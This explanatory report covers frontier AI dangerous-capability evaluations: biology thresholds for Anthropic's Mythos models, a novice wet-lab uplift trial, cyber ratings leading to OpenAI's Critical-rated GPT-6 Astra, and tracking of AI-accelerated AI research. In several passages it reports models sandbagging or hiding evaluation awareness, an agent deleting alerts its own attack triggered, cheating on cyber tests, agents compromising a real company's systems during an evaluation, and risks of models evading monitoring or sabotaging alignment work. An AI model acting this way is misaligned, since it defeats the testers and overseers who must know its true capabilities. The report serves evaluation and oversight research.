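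A precautionary rating tends to carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic wrote that, given its results, it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because it had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier models. It also says that once the matching protections are in place, it may examine less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it means that nobody may ever establish when, or whether, a model first crossed the threshold.

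### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5

Whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 was a close call. To assess this, Anthropic used automated tests, expert red teaming and several exercises with teams of people. The automated tests are listed below, with the scores Anthropic would consider notable.

| Automated test | Notable result | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
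| Virology questions that include images | At least the expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | For low concern, success with all 10 pathogens on at least one check | 2 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Reached on both parts |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Reached |

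The virology tasks and the screening test bear on CB-1, and the RNA and virus-shell tests bear on CB-2. On the planning task where Mythos 5 scored 0.77, its predecessor Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps credited by the grading rubric, and does not think the model had become less capable. This is plausible, but it would mean that a change in writing style moved the score from above the mark to below it.

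In the exercises with people, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps after stress-testing. In a separate chemistry trial, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who could use the model with three who could use only the internet.

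The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

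Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise cannot establish that, because every pair had the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been over 16 hours without it. Three pairs on each side is also a small sample. The result is still worrying evidence, because CB-2 is about replacing specialists.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below the threshold. The model rarely proposed anything reviewers considered genuinely new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It often continued with a user's plan even after detecting a flaw in it, and its early timelines and designs were too optimistic. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it did not know whether they would work. Anthropic called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier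 models.

Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially increase its chances of success. That is not enough to cross CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, which requires a model to replace scarce experts rather than only help them. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in version 3.3 of its policy. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in which the company regarded the new wording as a clarification and thought its arguments about earlier models still held. That may be right, but the wording matters a great deal in a case this close, and Anthropic both wrote and applied it.

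Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable, and Anthropic kept it below CB-2 for similar reasons. Its red teaming shows how much can depend on a small panel. Two chemistry experts rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and scored it 0.

### A randomised trial with 153 beginners

None of these exercises tested beginners doing laboratory work, although the High and CB-1 thresholds are about beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that did. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

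The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The second group's access roughly matched OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

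The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped, harmed or made no difference, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

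The trial had so little power because the work was much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters also expected more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

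Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 beginners could complete a task unaided, the central estimate is that about 14 could with AI, with an interval from about 7 to 26. The estimated probability of any improvement is 85.5%. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered beforehand.

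Hong and colleagues' trial therefore neither confirms nor excludes meaningful uplift. The interval includes no effect, but it also includes more than a doubling, and an increase that large would matter a great deal among people trying to make a weapon. Developers have not agreed on how much uplift counts as meaningful, and OpenAI's threshold gives no number. The trial does make an average uplift much above 2.6 times per task unlikely for these participants and models, which is useful evidence against the idea that AI in 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist within a couple of months.

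Most of the smaller results favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells better by watching than by reading.

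The main limit on what the trial implies now is that participants used models from mid-2025. They began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in August. Mythos 5 came out almost a year after the trial began. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier. The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but might have more than eight weeks and could practise with the models outside fixed hours.

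### Tests at the computer and newer trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval starts almost exactly where that of Hong and colleagues ends, but the two trials measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

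That gap could change as laboratories automate. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks, including writing code for liquid-handling robots. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. An attacker with such equipment would depend less on the manual skill that the beginners in Cambridge lacked.

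In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection ran a newer trial, also without a laboratory, for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial tested whether an early version of Reflection's Beam model was more helpful than Kimi K3, another company's model, to a beginner planning the reconstruction of a virus. The plans were judged against 14 indicators of whether they might work.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, though it acknowledged that the sample was small and had a significant outlier. That is a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows, because a trial that small could easily miss a real effect. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3, rather than with the tools of 2021, can indicate what Beam adds to the AI people already have, but not how much help that AI provides. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable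 models, which would come closer to what the thresholds describe.

### Elicitation and benchmarks that stop being useful

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. People keep finding better prompts and building better tools after release, so the same model can become more useful to an attacker without further training. The company says it allows for this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

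Beginners also get less out of a model than it can provide. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than beginners working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But using AI more did not predict success in the cell task, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap. A trial with untrained beginners may understate what a practised user could do, while a test of the model alone may overstate what a beginner could do. One compromise is to test teams that include an experienced user of language models, as Anthropic did with its three-person teams.

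Benchmarks have a different problem. They saturate when models score so high that the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Mythos 5's score on virology questions with images was more than twice the expert average. Such tests can no longer rule out dangerous capability, but they also cannot establish that a model has crossed a threshold, so further high scores add little to what the team already knew.

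*Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model saturated many concrete evaluations, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low depended on judgement. Since adopting version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. This approach fits the evidence better but gives outsiders fewer fixed standards to hold the company to.

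Teams can also write harder tests. Anthropic's RNA and virus-shell tests use unpublished sequences, so a model cannot have memorised the answers from its training data. These tests still measure only parts of the work, and they will saturate too as models improve.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Measured rates can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything that shows it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models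 will get better at spotting tests and mention it less.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is less of a problem for capability tests than for tests of good behaviour. If the model still does its best, the score is valid. But if it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, a low score cannot rule out that it has the capability.

Anthropic has seen a mild form of this in biology. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the dangerous or dual-use tasks, even though Anthropic had removed its safeguards. Anthropic thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is easy to accept for CB-1, because the company already treated the model as past that threshold. The problem matters more for CB-2, because much of the evidence that the model was weak at coming up with new ideas came from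 red teaming and uplift trials that used the helpful-only version. Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests and the crop exercise on the final model, which it did not consider prone to this problem on those tasks.

If testers cannot work around sandbagging, they must use OpenAI's cautious upper limit. They could, for example, count as correct every question on which the model appeared to hold back. This only protects against sandbagging that someone has noticed, which is one reason to combine automated scores with assessments by experts who work with the model for many hours.

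A team that is still unsure can treat the model as over the threshold, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. At the High threshold, OpenAI can do this and still release the model with the required safeguards. A Critical rating in biology would be much more disruptive, because it would halt development under the 2025 framework. The incentive to be cautious is therefore weakest at the threshold where a mistake would do the most harm. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 and treated it as if it had, but placed the same model below CB-2 while describing it as near that threshold. It did add restrictions on advanced biology to the version for general release, which gave the public some of the protection that a higher rating might have brought.

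## Tracking cyber capability up to the first Critical rating

Cybersecurity was the first category in which OpenAI rated a model Critical. Its best coding model was still below High in November 2025, but GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical by September 2026. Testers can measure a model's cyber capability more directly than its ability to help with a pathogen, because they can let it attack real software on an isolated computer. These tests are safe only if the isolation works. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation compromised a real company's systems.

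### What High and Critical mean

Most cyberattacks need a vulnerability (a flaw in a system) and an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High cyber threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

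A model can reach Critical in two ways. It could, with suitable tools and no human guidance, produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. Or it could devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

An end-to-end operation is a whole attack, from exploring a network to reaching the goal, such as stealing data. A hardened target is a system whose owners have made it difficult to attack, for example by fixing known flaws, limiting what each program can do and watching for intruders. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no patch exists.

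The High rating mainly concerns the volume of attacks, since a model that automates familiar attacks lets the same number of attackers carry out more of them. The Critical rating concerns attacks that are new to defenders, which OpenAI considers the most serious because they are scarce and unpredictable. But OpenAI's definitions don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is, so people who agree on the test results can still disagree about the rating.

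OpenAI also worries that a model could get past the company's own sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach) and monitoring, which could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A High rating in cybersecurity therefore requires safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

### From isolated challenges to real software

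The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to exploit the system's weakness to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used such challenges for years. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

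These challenges measure individual skills. A model that fails the easy ones is unlikely to run a serious attack, but one that passes may still be unable to plan an operation, hide it or recover when something goes wrong.

Other tests use known flaws in real software. ExploitBench gives a model 41 past vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of a major browser, along with the patches that fixed them, and scores how far the model gets towards running its own code. It therefore tests exploit development and gives little evidence of whether the model could have found the flaws. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of them.

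Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines that the model has to move between on its own. They are closer to a real operation than isolated challenges are, but most have weak defences and less clutter than a network in everyday use. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, suggests that these differences matter. Frontier systems completed a fair share of its tasks and sometimes got past defences on individual machines, but their results varied a lot between runs. They struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and set off warning signals when the network had defences.

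Testers can also have a model look for flaws in current software in a laboratory, without planting any. If the model finds a new vulnerability and exploits it, that is direct evidence for the first route to Critical. But it doesn't show that the model could sustain an attack against an organisation whose staff notice and respond.

A model may succeed in any of these tests by a route the testers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score if the shortcut exists only because of how the testers built the test. But a real attacker wouldn't care whether a route was intended, so testers have to check how the model succeeded before they discount the result.

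### The precautionary High rating

OpenAI gave some notice of the first High rating. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged the model to be below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* also placed the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why. Staff had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. They tested each skill separately and set a "canary" threshold for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

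| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, with known flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range, with 15 scenarios | End-to-end operations | 53% | 80% |

Most of the change came from the range, where the newer model passed 12 scenarios and the older one passed 8. The gap on CVE-Bench was about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI counted a range scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success on each trial would pass a scenario about 81% of the time, so a pass shows that the model can carry out the attack but is little evidence that it can do so reliably.

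Some of the successes were still impressive. In one scenario, the model detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, analysed it and exploited it without the hints that earlier models had needed. In another, it found a secret that the testers had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the alerts its own actions had triggered. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario.

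The outside evidence was weaker. Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 72% on its vulnerability challenges, compared with 80% for the older GPT-5.2-thinking. That comparison is rough because Irregular used different software to run the two models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, and that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for that rating. It applied the rating because it could no longer rule High out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less careful, writing on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's written assessment is the better guide, because the canary tests were too easy for a pass to confirm the rating. They included neither well-defended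 targets nor the long campaigns in OpenAI's threat model.

### AISI's simulated corporate network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. To steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, the attacker must move between machines, collect passwords and analyse unfamiliar software. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps into nine milestones and give the model standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

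In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

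Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 11% to 60% after three successes and roughly 31% to 83% after six. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate near 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better, though it probably was, since it also finished a range that no model had finished before.

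Even the low end of the range is worrying if failed attempts have no consequences. An attacker with an 11% chance per attempt would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Against real defenders, though, a failed attempt could reveal the attack and make the next one harder. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once inside, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

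AISI also estimates how quickly this ability is growing, using a separate set of narrower tasks. It measures or estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9.

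Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Without this limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length. Experts had also timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and few of the longest ones. The remaining times were estimates.

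The 4.7-month doubling time is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is removed from the data. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, but they measure a broader skill. AISI's evidence therefore supports rapid growth up to early 2026 much better than it supports any exact rate after that.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

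OpenAI released several more models after GPT-5.3-Codex and rated none of those up to GPT-5.6 Sol above High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders could not check the finding. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

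On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* replaced "cannot rule out" with a statement that the model met the threshold. It reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, but this was weak evidence because the test partly measured memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later with the release, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but still managed to run its own code by using a different known flaw that it recalled from memory.

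OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. On another internal test, with software similar to what OpenAI uses to isolate its own models, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. This result is also relevant to OpenAI's concern that a model could get past its controls, although the company says it does not rely on this software alone.

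The evidence closest to the Critical definition came from expert-led trials on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual security measures, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

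Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on current, real-world software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found zero-days in several widely used products, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case, Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine with the browser's sandbox turned off. A complete attack on an ordinary browser would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

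OpenAI's experts and Irregular may both be right. They tested different targets under different conditions, and OpenAI gave Astra many hours and a large group of helpers for each target. OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that remain unpatched, so outsiders cannot compare the targets. The trials show that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in at least two hardened products without expert guidance. The trials are weaker evidence that it could do this in "many" critical systems or develop exploits "of all severity levels".

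There is also less published evidence for the second route to Critical, a novel attack carried out from start to finish. Astra solved 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, which shows that it can carry out long operations. But on Irregular's tests of evading detection, an ability an attacker needs against a monitored target, it averaged 52%, almost no improvement over Sol's 51%.

OpenAI was still right to apply the rating. The threshold would be useless as a precaution if a model had to break into every important system before meeting it, and Astra had already done something that defenders cannot prepare for by patching known flaws. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its short public summary, states without qualification that Astra meets the threshold. It would have been more accurate to say that Astra clearly met part of the definition and that OpenAI judged the rest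 from a small sample of targets. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the broadly available version came with limits on advanced cyber work.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reached a similar level of capability but did not give a comparable rating, because its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was concerned about the model's cyber skills, so it restricted access to selected organisations. They received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, along with up to $100 million in credits.

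*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch AI considered the jump in exploit development clear but was less sure of one in finding vulnerabilities. In May, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they may also have spent much more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

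Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for cyber. Its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out before GPT-5.3-Codex, included a result from Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores on this test were comparable between companies, so it gives a rough common scale. The figures for Sol and Astra come from Irregular's later report.

| Model | Developer | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
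|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

OpenAI rated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol High, although one scored 0% and the other 27%. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Sol but had no cyber rating. A rating therefore shows which of a company's rules apply to a model, but it is a poor way to compare models, even within one company. A single benchmark cannot replace a full assessment either, and the wide gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the newest models is partly due to their release dates.

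### Whether the High threshold came early enough

Nearly seven months passed between OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity and its first Critical one, but OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to each. In February it could not rule out High, whereas by September it believed that Astra had met Critical. Measured by the same standard, the gap was almost exactly six months, from 5 February to the August announcement that OpenAI could not rule out Critical. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in that period.

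The High rating did prompt useful preparation. OpenAI introduced monitoring and an identity-checked access programme with GPT-5.3-Codex, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. It could build on this work for Astra. Without an intermediate threshold, it would have had to develop these protections for a model that was already Critical.

Despite the warning, OpenAI was not ready for a Critical model. Critical safeguards should have been in place during development, but OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after the model existed. Six months might have been enough time to write a standard for those safeguards, but OpenAI had not published one when the tests showed it was needed.

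The rating also gave outsiders little idea of how close models were to Critical, since every model from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. OpenAI's tests for High couldn't show this either, because models eventually scored so well on the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench that the company had retired both by the time it released Astra. Harder tests with published scores, such as CyScenarioBench, better showed models getting closer to Critical. To use these scores as a warning, a company would need to set a score below Critical at which it must have the next safeguards ready.

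The time before other people have similar capabilities may also be short. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag holds for Astra, open-weight models with similar abilities would be available between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's monitoring and access rules would not cover them. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the lag for a model as capable as Astra could be longer.

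## Tracking AI systems that speed up AI research

Six months passed between OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity and its first model that might be Critical. If AI systems doubled the pace of AI research, a similar advance might take three months. That would halve the time testers have to write harder tests and security staff have to build protections.

OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as a model's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. Faster research could cause harm indirectly. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can identify and reduce them. This is the main reason to track self-improvement, because every other safeguard depends on staff learning what a model can do before it does harm. Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's head of preparedness, later moved to work on this subject.

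AI systems that carry out research also have access that no customer has. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that these systems could sabotage alignment experiments or tamper with the training of later models. The most extreme form of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

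Faster research could help safety too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data cannot show whether it would do so fast enough. Anthropic estimates that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% if only AI-driven research is counted. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and computing power an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people. Even so, most of the extra speed is probably going to other work.

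### Where each developer draws the line

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact, relative to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI intends this threshold as an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, the company wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that a Critical model would need. At High, it specifically requires only security controls.

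OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, recognised by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

The lagging indicator could confirm the problem very late. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to see whether the pace lasted would have built about three more generations of models. An earlier warning has to come from the leading indicator, but OpenAI's framework does not specify a test for a "superhuman" research scientist.

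OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that the halt it requires at Critical would slow research much less if it applied to only one model. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its cyber capabilities, the share of chips it gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls restrict one. A halt prompted by self-improvement capabilities would also have to stop the restricted model from helping with research on other models.

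OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places self-improvement under loss of control. At its middle tier, a model has broadly the same impact as an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks. At the top tier, the model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. OpenAI combines these abilities with the ability to evade monitoring, so it is unclear how the framework would classify a model that is excellent at research but poor at evading monitoring.

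Anthropic asks whether AI has at least doubled the pace of AI progress and whether the increase has lasted. The doubling must be due to AI, so gains from more staff, more chips or better human ideas don't count. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

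Anthropic's threshold for research speed is much lower than OpenAI's, and so more cautious. If AI tripled the pace of research at both companies for a year, Anthropic would have passed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be short of its lagging indicator for Critical. However, Anthropic's test requires the company to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

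### Why large local gains can mean a small overall one

In a hypothetical example, a research project takes ten weeks without AI. AI makes half of the work five times as fast, cutting that half from five weeks to one. The other half still takes five weeks, so the project now takes six weeks and research goes 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of the time by a factor of s, then:

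overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI speeds up work that takes half of the research time, overall speed can at most double, even if AI does that work instantly. If AI makes the work it helps with five times faster, that work must account for 62.5% of the original time for overall speed to double. Research can reach OpenAI's fivefold mark only if the work that AI does not speed up took at most 20% of the original time.

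Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process brings limited gains if the other parts stay slow. Anthropic says it ran into a textbook example as Claude wrote more code and human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

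The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. They may instead run many more experiments once experiments become easy, and some of those may produce ideas they would otherwise have missed. A shortage of chips would reduce the overall gain, because researchers would have to wait for computing time however quickly they wrote the code. The calculation is therefore useful as a reminder that speeding up one part of research doesn't speed up the whole by the same amount, but it is a poor forecast of what a particular company will achieve.

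### Anthropic's index and the twofold test

The laboratories produce all the regular measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Outsiders can question the methods, but they usually cannot repeat the measurements.

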